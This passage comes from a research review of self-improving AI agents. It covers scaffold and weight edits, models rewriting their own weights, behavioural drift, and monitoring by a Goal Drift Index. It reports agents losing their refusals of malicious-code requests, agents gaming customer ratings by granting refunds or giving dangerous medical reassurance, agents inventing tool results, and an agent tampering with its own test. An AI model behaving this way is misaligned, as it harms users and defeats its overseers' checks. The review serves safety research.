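The agent was right 70.3% of the time without notes, 76.8% with notes from the writer that saw no failures, and 80.9% with notes from the writer that saw them. Reading the failures added 4.0 points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.7), and about 60% of the total improvement came from notes written without seeing them. Both writers knew the rules the agent was supposed to follow. The experiment therefore tested how well a writer can phrase a known rule for a smaller model, and provides little evidence about how well a writer can discover one.

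The improvement did not carry over to whole conversations. On 114 customer service tasks, each run four times, the success rate was 82.9% without the notes and 81.6% with them. With the notes, the number of conversations in which the agent changed an order's items before its address fell from six to zero, but that mistake was evidently too rare, or too rarely the cause of failure, to affect the overall result. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 3.3, so a small benefit remains possible.

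Mitra and Saluja also cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that evolving a scaffold did no better than running the original agent several times in parallel on the same budget. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore try parallel runs, which are simpler, before building an improvement loop.

### Why lessons fail to help

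An agent may fail to improve because it cannot follow good advice or because it has not received any. To distinguish these explanations, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two frozen 7-billion-parameter models on text games in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*. The researchers wrote rules of 15 to 38 words each and specified which kind of game each rule applied to. The success rate rose from 15.63% to 20.63%, so the models could evidently follow useful text with that help.

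Rules that a model wrote from the agents' own attempts did not reliably help. Ray and Goyal tried three ways of improving them, each with its own set of tests:

- Full step-by-step records gave better rules than short summaries, by 3.75 points, but the agents still did 1.88 points worse than with their original prompt.
- Comparing two actions taken from the same point in a game gave rules that scored 1.25 points below the original prompt.
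- GEPA, which revises a prompt over many rounds, scored 1.25 points above it after 642 practice games. The result was within the range of chance, and one of the two models got worse.

A game may last dozens of steps, and a loss does not show which one was wrong. Comparing actions from the same point shows which move was better there, but a usable rule must also specify when that move applies. The model that wrote the rules often lost this information, either by copying details of one game or by turning a local observation into advice too broad to be true. In a manual check of 32 rules, Ray and Goyal found that seven were well founded and could be carried out. Nine were too general, and the other sixteen were wrong, malformed or shortcuts.

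Selection then failed to remove the bad rules. The comparison of actions used only eight validation games of each kind, far too few to detect an effect of a few points.

Hu found that ACE gave no consistent improvement on Toolathlon, a varied set of tasks with software tools, and audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed a fault in the agent. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so the audit is not an estimate of how many Toolathlon tasks are faulty. An agent can learn a false lesson from such tasks by changing its behaviour to avoid an error in the scoring program.

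Mitra and Saluja found the same problem in a benchmark of tool use. Two model-based reviewers, who had not seen the agent's attempts, judged 146 of 240 test cases clearly defective, almost always because the scoring program would reject a correct response. A lesson that had raised the score by 4.9 points during selection lowered it by 0.3 points on new tasks. A neutral note, which told the agent only that it could call functions and should handle each request, raised the score by 4.5 points. This exploratory result suggests that some learned notes get credit for an effect that almost any added text would have. Defective tests can also hide real improvements, so these null results are weaker evidence against learning than they appear.

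Model size probably explains part of the contrast with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Most of these negative results come from models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, which is consistent with Xue and Yang's finding that only a strong model benefited from designing its own procedure. The type of change may matter as much. The coding agents could write tools, which do the same thing every time the model calls them, while the agents in the negative studies mostly collected advice, which the model may ignore.

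### Adding training to scaffold changes

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combined scaffold edits and weight updates in one system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the scaffold of an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b until the agent's score stopped rising. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which adjusted the agent's weights through an adapter.

The agent was tested on three tasks. On LawBench, it had to choose the right criminal charge from 191 possibilities in Chinese law. The second task was to write a fast program for a calculation used in protein structure prediction, scored as 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds. The third was to restore missing values in measurements of gene activity. The final column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the total gain came before training.

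| Task | First scaffold | Improved scaffold | Scaffold and training | Share of gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Program speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Gene data score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

The reported results suggest that an agent with fixed weights would give up 20 points on LawBench and a program that runs 12 times as fast. Some of the LawBench improvement may come from fitting the 913 test cases, because the figure is not a held-out result. During training, the system ran the agent's classification programs on the test cases to calculate the reward. The outside model also received scores and full logs from the evaluation data while it edited the scaffold.

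The 50% that the agent reached on LawBench before its language model was trained came largely from a conventional text classifier, which counts short sequences of characters and learns from labelled cases which charges they indicate. The classifier has trained weights of its own, so the agent gained a new skill by training a smaller model and using it as a tool while the language model stayed fixed. A rule against tools that query stronger models would not cover this case.

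On the gene data, the gain after training came from two lines of code that the fixed-weight agent had not produced. They replaced negative numbers with zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers, as counts of molecules should be. An engineer could get the same result from the untrained model by pasting those lines into the scaffold, so this example does not support Hebbar and colleagues' argument that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold edit can provide.

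The fast program is also text, so once training has produced it, an operator can save it in the skill library and discard the trained weights. In tasks like these, the useful result is code that people can check and reuse, and training is a way to find it. Without weight updates, the agent has a harder time finding such code, but it can still store what someone else has found. The restriction is likely to be a bigger handicap for skills that the agent must apply afresh to each case, such as judging whether a customer's story is plausible.

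Hebbar and colleagues did not test training without the scaffold changes, or include a third group that used the training budget for more scaffold edits. The table therefore shows what training added after one search for scaffold edits had stalled. A longer search, or a better model writing the edits, might have found the two missing lines.

### Safety from skills and from training

An agent's safety can also be improved through its scaffold or its weights. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeEvolve* that changing only one of them does not make an agent safe for long. A weak model may ignore detailed instructions midway through a long task. A model trained with one fixed scaffold may be unprepared for new kinds of failure.

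The system collects the agent's failures in simulated tasks and has a stronger model edit either the safety prompt or a library of safety skills, one at a time. It keeps an edit only if the edit improves the average reward on the same tasks without reducing safety or usefulness. It then trains the agent with the skills in its input, first on successful examples and later by reinforcement learning.

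The table gives results for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. AgentDojo hides hostile instructions in material such as emails and web pages, and the attack rate is the share of cases in which the agent follows them. AgentHarm makes harmful requests directly, and a higher harm score means the agent did more of what was requested.

| Version of the agent | Attack rate | AgentDojo tasks solved | Harm score | Score on harmless AgentHarm tasks |
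|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.37% | 59.79% | 56.45 | 83.09 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.77% | 30.93% | 63.82 | 85.30 |
| New skills only | 0.92% | 64.95% | 16.80 | 77.46 |
| New skills and training | 0.79% | 61.86% | 12.27 | 71.31 |

The skills alone account for about 90% of the fall in both the attack rate and the harm score. Training produced the rest but lowered the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks by six points. Reinforcement learning by itself made the agent more willing to carry out harmful requests and halved the number of ordinary tasks it solved. Other training methods did better than reinforcement learning, but all did much worse than the skills on harmful requests.

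Training helped the second model, an earlier Qwen model of the same size, in a different way. The skills alone reduced its attack rate from 13.38% to 2.03% and its harm score from 34.96 to 15.17. Adding training made both slightly worse, at 2.42% and 15.47. But the trained agent solved 60.82% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 49.48% without training, and refused 71.93% of harmful requests, compared with 22.85%. The untrained agent may have attempted many harmful tasks and failed, which would keep its harm score low without making it trustworthy.

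These results support the combination as a compromise between safety and usefulness. They don't show that either part fails to provide lasting safety, because each benchmark measures the agent at only one point in time. To test durability, researchers would have to let the agents keep working and changing, then test them again. They could also delete the skills from the trained agent and measure how much of its caution remains. If most of it remains, training would offer some protection when an agent removes its own safety instructions.

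How well the skills worked depended on the model using them. When Mao and colleagues gave the skill library to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it helped only slightly. With the library, an 8-billion-parameter model became safer but sometimes solved fewer tasks under attack. A library that passed its tests on one base model therefore needs retesting when the base model changes.

### Models that edit their own weights

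Reinforcement learning needs many examples and a lot of computing power. In November 2026, several groups reported a way of changing W that needs fewer resources, in which a language model writes short programs that alter chosen weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from the University of Illinois and other universities, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen3.5 family access to their own weights and to their graded answers on mathematics problems. In each session, a model could run up to 200 pieces of code and make up to 20 batches of test runs on itself. The software blocked gradients and optimisers.

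One kind of edit has the form

W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

Here W is a weight matrix, and u is a direction in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The edit weakens the matrix's contribution along u by a fraction α. In one session, the 27-billion-parameter model compared its hidden states on answers it had finished with those on answers that had run out of tokens. It used the difference as u and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices in an early layer. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

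The researchers then added a gate that tested each edit once on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions with this gate, the model withdrew its edit five times. Of the three edits it submitted, one raised accuracy to 63.8%, another to 61.3%, and the third made no significant difference. The sessions that produced the two large gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Every session started from the original weights, so neither gain built on an earlier improvement.

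The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which left fewer answers unfinished at the 16,384-token limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit helped the model stop, but there is no sign that the model learned any mathematics from it.

Smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights until it could solve none of the practice problems it tried, and eventually withdrew its changes. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve this way emerges with scale, but the comparison is uneven because the largest model's successful sessions used a shorter token limit, which left time for more tests. When it worked with the same limit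 as the others, it also withdrew its edit.

A much smaller model has since improved itself with more help from its scaffold. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. Its software restricted edits to a few simple operations, tested each one on practice questions and kept only those that raised the score. In the best of many runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on the harder MATH500. In ordinary runs, which the researchers had picked in advance, the average gains were 24.7 and 7.7 percentage points.

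The model did not seem to understand its edits. When the software listed the layers in order, 62% of the valid edits changed the first one. The model explained one of its most successful edits as undoing a multiplication, but the edit performed that multiplication. On GSM8K, a program that proposed random edits under one of the two test set-ups reached 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for the model. The model did better than chance on MATH500, where random edits with the same budget produced no improvement. But a copy of the model that never received its own edits proposed changes that were about as good, so the cycle of improvement did not make the model better at editing.

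Ling and colleagues also explain why such crude changes work. The original model failed to finish about 90% of the questions, often because it repeated itself, and nearly every answer that an edit corrected was one the original had left unfinished. Almost anything that breaks the repetition raises the score. A model without such an obvious fault would improve much less.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from mathematics to an agent that acts through text in a simulated household. The agent works during the "day" and may edit its weights at "night", when it reads its records and tests changes on practice tasks. Any change must pass a final test on reserved tasks. Over four nights, the 27-billion-parameter agent kept one edit, which took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor. Its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, and it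 used about 8% fewer tokens per attempt. None of the three smaller models produced an edit that passed.

Only one of the four nights produced an improvement, which is too few to show the continual self-improvement the researchers describe. The edit that night also addressed a familiar fault. The agent's replies were limited to 512 tokens, and 45.9% of its steps on the held-out tasks ended without an action, mostly because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. The edit reduced that share to 39.5%.

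These edits complicate the argument that text changes, unlike weight changes, are readable. A reviewer can read a one-line program that adds 0.5 to a setting, and an operator can reverse the change by subtracting 0.5. But as with a prompt edit, reading the line does not reveal its effects. The mistaken explanations in *Self-WSP* make this worse, because a reviewer who trusted them would approve changes for false reasons.

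### What the restriction costs

Neither of the studies by Fan and colleagues shows that the agent needed new weights. Their main results compare an edited model with an unchanged one, so they don't measure whether an edit works better than a change in C. A scaffold can count repeated sentences and interrupt the model, ask for a final answer before the tokens run out, or raise the token limit. An agent restricted to runtime policy could propose any of these remedies after reading the same records. Until someone tests these remedies with the same number of trials, the gains of 6.6 and 3.6 points are at most loose estimates of how much the restriction lowers performance.

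Regardless of these comparisons, weight edits have the advantage of adding nothing to the model's input, whereas the scaffold has to supply stored text again on every call. If a household agent carried 3,000 tokens of lessons and took 50 steps on a task, the model would process 150,000 extra tokens per task, although software can reuse some of that work. For the ticket agent, which might need only one or two calls per ticket, the same lessons would add only 3,000 to 6,000 tokens. The restriction therefore adds the most computation for agents that take many short steps.

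How much performance an agent still loses without weight updates depends on the task. The best available comparison is still *SIA*, where weight updates accounted for between a fifth and nearly all of the total gain. Two of its three results were code that an agent with fixed weights could have stored and used. That leaves little evidence on skills that are hard to write down, where fixed weights should limit an agent most unless operators train those skills into a later base model.

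A fair test would give two copies of the same agent the same failures, outside help and spending limit, but let one change only C and the other change both C and W. Researchers would run several copies of each to allow for luck. They would also run three controls: an agent that spent its budget on repeated attempts, one given a neutral note, and one that made random edits. All the agents would then be scored on fresh tasks by a checked scoring program. The difference in scores between the two kinds of self-improving agent would measure how much performance is lost by not changing W, and comparing them with the controls would show whether either had learned anything.

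## Controlled experiments on behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a change in what an agent does that builds up over many updates and that nobody explicitly approved. An agent can become less careful while getting better at its tasks, and a benchmark score measures only the improvement. Researchers therefore look for drift by giving the agent the same safety test before and after it improves itself.

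*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on four kinds of change to an agent: training the model, storing memories, creating or adopting tools, and redesigning the workflow. Only training alters the weights. The experiments found safety problems with all four, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

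The most striking result with fixed weights comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into written strategies and uses them on new problems. The agent used Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, and worked for three rounds on 50 ordinary software faults from SWE-bench. Shao and colleagues then added the resulting strategies to the model's input and gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware.

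The model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which it wrote working malicious code, rose from 0.6% (1 request) to 20.6% (33 requests). In the other 40 cases with the strategies, the model tried to comply, but its code did not count as a successful attack.

The same strategies raised the agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 46% to 60%, so a gate based only on that score would have accepted them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against inferring safety from capability in this way. A gate protects an agent's refusals only if its tests include requests that the agent should refuse.

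This result comes from one model with one set of strategies. The original prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant, while the later prompt was much longer and invited the model to learn from earlier successes. The lower refusal rate could therefore be due to the strategies, the length of the prompt or the invitation to learn from earlier successes.

### Why harmless experience weakens caution

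Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the explanation based on length. Agents built on seven different base models collected experience on harmless tasks, either browsing the web or doing chores in a simulated household. The models' weights stayed fixed. For each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant records and added them to the model's input. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out.

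The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three safety tests when the models used a memory that the researchers had built in advance and frozen. The increases ranged from 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 17% to 23% on BrowserART, a test of harmful tasks in a web browser, and from 30.1% to 39.0% on harmful household instructions.

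In a second set of runs, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. The researchers removed the retrieved records and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. The table gives averages for the five models in this comparison, calculated from the published figures.

| Attack success rate | Before self-improvement | With stored experience | With longer instructions instead |
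|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length therefore explains almost none of the change. The control is less informative about which feature of the records matters, because it replaced descriptions of completed tasks with instructions. Unrelated records of completed tasks might have had some of the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which a safe response had become unsafe. In many, the agent took a general routine from the records, such as opening something and placing an object inside, and applied it to a harmful request. In others, the records contained an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. The records contained examples of how to finish tasks but none of when to stop, which made the agent more likely to act and less likely to refuse. Retrieving more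 records at a time made the agent less safe, even though each record was harmless.

But some of the increase came from greater competence rather than less caution. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the unsafe changes occurred mainly because the records helped the agent write its commands in the right format. In those cases, the agent may have been just as willing to do harm before, but unable to. Researchers therefore need refusal rates as well as attack success rates to tell the two causes apart.

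When the agents kept adding to their memory, safety worsened early and then levelled off, and no model regained its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety fell further. These agents met only harmless tasks, so they had no refusals to learn from. Zhao and colleagues then mixed in 50 harmful tasks and controlled which outcomes entered the memory. Storing records of harmful tasks that the agent had carried out made it even less safe. Records of refusals largely prevented the decline, but the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

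Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code may make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that flawed examples making up only 1% to 5% of the data were enough to cause dishonesty in other areas. Those results involve training, but *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misbehaviour. An agent that stores its own careless work as an example to follow could create the same conditions without any change to its weights.

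SE-Agent's strategies came from repairing ordinary software, so a reviewer who searched them for malicious content would probably have found nothing to reject. This seriously weakens the argument that people can catch harmful changes by reading them.

### Changes to weights and workflows

Training on harmless tasks also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents programming problems, solves them and is trained on the results by reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four models. In a separate run of 200 training steps, tested every ten steps, the share fell gradually.

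The training problems contained nothing openly harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning had caused the drop in safety, the researchers fine-tuned the original version of one model on the problems it had solved correctly. This ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers lowered safety from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5%.

Another model learned to operate a computer by training on tasks that a second program made steadily harder. After this training, it completed 55.3% of the unsafe actions in a test of 140 cases, up from 39.5% before. It had refused to insert a frightening image into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but now it tried to do so. It also became much more likely to fall for phishing websites. It improved on one of the ten kinds of case, but the results for each kind are unreliable because each had only about 14 cases.

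Agents can lose the same caution through a new workflow. AFlow is a program that searches for better ways of arranging calls to a model. Starting with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B, it made 20 rounds of changes and tested them on programming exercises. In the winning workflow, the model generated three solutions and then selected one as the best. This raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

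A simple calculation shows how an innocent-looking design can do this. Suppose that each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and that the final step always prefers code to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

That is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because the attempts are not really independent when the same model is more likely to refuse some requests than others. Shao and colleagues found another cause in the final step, which tended to choose the most detailed solution. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server instead of code that only printed a message.

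The next table collects the RedCode-Gen results. Its last two columns are calculated from the published refusal rates. AgentNet stores records of past successes and failures and retrieves those that resemble the current task.

| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Qwen3-Coder, 480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 45.0 | 45% |
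| Memory (AgentNet) | Qwen2.5, 72B | 46.3% | 11.9% | 34.4 | 74% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Qwen2.5, 72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 30.7 | 85% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero) | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 31.3% | 0.6% | 30.7 | 98% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero) | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 32.5% | 5.0% | 27.5 | 85% |

The two memory systems did the most damage in percentage points, but training the 7-billion-parameter model caused the largest proportional loss of refusals. Neither ranking shows whether text or weight updates are more dangerous, because the models differ in size and in how cautious they were at the start. The amounts of change also differ, and there is no common unit for comparing three rounds of note-taking with a reinforcement learning run.

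Even the two rows with the same base model are hard to compare. Shao and colleagues conclude that this model was more vulnerable to workflow changes than to stored memory. Attack success rose more with the new workflow (28.7 points, compared with 21.9), but refusals fell by more points with the memory. The model also refused 46.3% of requests before one experiment and 36.3% before the other, so the set-ups differed from the start.

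Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared text and weight updates on the same task. Such an experiment would give two copies of one model the same records of past work. One copy would store the records as text and the other would train on them, until both had improved equally at their ordinary tasks. Researchers would then give both copies the same harmful requests. Without this comparison, the evidence shows that fixing the weights does not prevent drift, but not whether doing so reduces drift.

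### Learning the wrong lesson from ratings

An agent may also learn to pursue a rating at the expense of the customer or the company. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described how feedback loops can produce reward hacking while a model is in use. If customers rated the ticket agent's replies, and angry customers gave high ratings whenever it promised a refund, the agent might record that promising refunds works. It might then promise more of them and receive more evidence for its rule, even though nobody had trained it to do this.

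Shao and colleagues tested how easily models follow a record of past interactions. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave the model six past interactions with each, three successful and three unsuccessful. The record suggested that a bad action would please the user. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund. In another, a user wrote that he had been shot in the chest and asked whether to go to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured him and suggested deep breathing, because similar advice had earned high ratings.

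None of the models gave an unsafe response without the memory. The table shows the number of unsafe responses with it, in one of three runs. Each field had ten cases. A language model judged the responses, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two of each model's 40 responses.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
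| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

The differences between models suggest that training affects how firmly a model resists a misleading record. Claude Sonnet 4 told the man with the gunshot wound to call an ambulance. It wrote that such advice had received low ratings, but that safety had to come first in a life-threatening emergency. Shao and colleagues suspect that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. This would explain why most models did better on finance than on customer service, though it fits the medical results less well.

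The researchers wrote the misleading records themselves, and the prompt in the customer service cases defined success as a rating of at least 90. The experiment therefore shows how models act on a bad record. Its rates don't estimate how often agents will build such a record or go wrong in use.

In a further experiment, the record developed naturally as an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on the same ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

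A single incident can therefore change an agent that has behaved well for dozens of rounds, whereas the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments became less safe early on. An operator who tests an agent once a month could miss the change for weeks. However, the result is only a demonstration, because it comes from one scenario with ten test requests. The simulated evaluator's prompt, as printed in the paper, also rewards a seller for lying about a drone, although the scenario is customer service. This leaves some doubt about what earned the high ratings.

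Memory may also make other kinds of dishonesty more likely. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool did not work. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, Qwen3-Coder invented a result in 73.3% of cases, up from 63.3% without it, and GPT-4.1 did so in 70%, up from 60%. Each increase is only three more cases, so it could easily be chance.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives an agent three rounds of related decisions and stores each answer in its memory before the next round. Simulated users add feedback that favours unsafe answers. This design can show whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely, which a single before-and-after test cannot.

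The agent in these experiments games a rating that others give it, whereas a Darwin Gödel Machine agent tampered with its own test. A protected core does not stop an agent from learning to please a customer who gives high ratings for the wrong behaviour.

### Tools that carry a flaw forward

A tool that is safe for the task it was written for may be unsafe for the next. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it and save it. The second task was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose name contains a path to a protected part of the computer, and a tool that does not check names would put the file there.

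Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. Sometimes the stored tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

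These figures show that agents write and use insecure tools, but not that storing tools makes them less secure. Testing that would also require a comparison with agents that had to write new code for the second task. If those agents made the same mistakes equally often, the problem would be poor programming, not drift. Even then, reuse could spread one mistake to many later tasks.

Agents can also take tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked models to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the samples. But the instructions told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and use the code only for reference, which discouraged them from looking for malicious code. When asked to check for safety first, that model refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal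 rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%.

That is a large gain for one added instruction. But about three in ten malicious projects would still have become tools, and if an agent adopts many tools, just one malicious one is enough to leak its data. A security scan and an isolated environment would offer protection even if the model missed the malicious code. Shao and colleagues recommend both measures but did not test them.

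### What a reminder can repair

The researchers tried similarly simple remedies for the other kinds of change. They told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide each case for itself, and they told the final step of AFlow's workflow to avoid unsafe solutions. They trained one of the self-trained models further on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach safety. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the lost safety each remedy restored.

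| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Weights | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |

The reminder about memory also reduced unsafe responses in the cases with misleading ratings from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. It didn't reduce SE-Agent's success on 50 software tasks, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it is far from a complete fix, because the model's input still contains the same persuasive records, with only one cautious sentence to counter them.

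The higher figure for training does not show that weight changes are easier to repair, because that model had lost only 4.5 points and the test was different. The workflow remedy also relied on a person to find the step that caused the problem and then add the fix. An agent that keeps redesigning its workflow could remove that step and create the same problem elsewhere, unless the safety check sits in the protected core.

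The follow-up by Liu and colleagues, published in February 2026, suggests that the problem persists in newer models. They again examined misleading memories and unsafe tools, covering 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They concluded that reward hacking and unsafe tool reuse remain high enough to matter, and that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection. Several researchers worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

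However, Liu and colleagues also observed agents that exchanged messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that this may not reduce their safety. What an agent reads and stores evidently affects its safety more than whether it stores anything. Records of completed tasks and customer ratings both reward action, while social conversation may do so less.

### Measuring drift

All these experiments look for particular kinds of harm, but an operator may also want a warning about changes that nobody thought to test. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index, a number that measures how far a model's answers have moved from its first ones. It combines four differences, each between 0 and 1:

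GDI = 0.38 Δ_meaning + 0.12 Δ_words + 0.21 Δ_format + 0.29 Δ_distribution

To compare meanings, the software turns the first answer and the current one into lists of numbers, e_0 and e_t, and calculates

Δ_meaning = (1 − cos(e_0, e_t)) / 2

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The second term compares how often each word appears. The third compares features such as length and the use of lists, and the last compares recent answers as a group with the original ones. The researchers chose the weights and the alarm threshold using a small set of answers that people had labelled as showing drift or not.

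The index always uses the first version as its baseline. This avoids the weakness in Infinity Machine's gate, which compares each edit only with the version before it.

In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its answers to 189 problems in programming, mathematics and general knowledge, for up to 20 cycles each. The software also checked explicit rules, such as a ban on invented facts. It stopped the loop when any of these conditions applied:

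- The answer broke every one of the rules.
- The index rose above 0.44.
- The predicted risk of falling back to a lower quality passed a limit.
- Quality changed by less than 0.01 in three cycles in a row.
- The model reached the maximum number of cycles.

Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in general knowledge. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. But the general knowledge answers contained 170 rule violations, more than half of which were invented facts. An answer that violates only one rule still does not meet the first stopping condition, so the loop can continue.

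Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same loop without their safeguards, so the model might have drifted just as little on its own. They also give contradictory figures for how many problems reached a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The model revised its answers to the same problem, using feedback based partly on a known solution, so the experiment resembles extra effort on one task more than a lasting change to C. It provides little evidence about an agent that carries lessons from one task to the next.

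The ticket agent can illustrate a more basic limitation of the index. Suppose the agent's replies consist of a label and a short explanation. In one version, the agent sends a ticket about a stolen account to Billing instead of Security but writes almost the same explanation. In another, it chooses the right label but has started to write longer explanations as lists. The differences below are invented.

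| Difference | Weight | Wrong label | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Words | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Format | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Distribution | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Index | | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The harmless change would stop the loop but the harmful one would not, because the index measures the size of a change, and even a complete change of meaning has limited influence on it. If two answers are unrelated, their cosine is about 0, so the meaning term adds only 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19, less than half the threshold.

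Distance from the first version is also useful only if the first version was good. An agent that was unsafe from the start can remain unsafe and have an index of zero, while one that learns to behave better will register drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. They recommend keeping a copy from every cycle and having people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles.

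Direct tests of refusals avoid the problem with format because they measure a behaviour that operators care about. A fall as large as SE-Agent's is obvious with 160 requests, but small losses are much harder to see. On one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 56.6% to 58.4%. With 160 separate requests for each version, the standard error of such a difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so an operator would miss most changes of that size. If every update added another 1.8 points, the operator could detect the total only after about six updates, and only if they kept comparing the agent with its first version.

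## Experiments on rollback

Rollback means restoring an earlier saved version of an agent after a bad change. In one experiment, about two-thirds of a shift in an agent's behaviour remained after a rollback. A rollback that restores everything that determines an agent's behaviour should reverse the whole shift.

### Why a complete restore works

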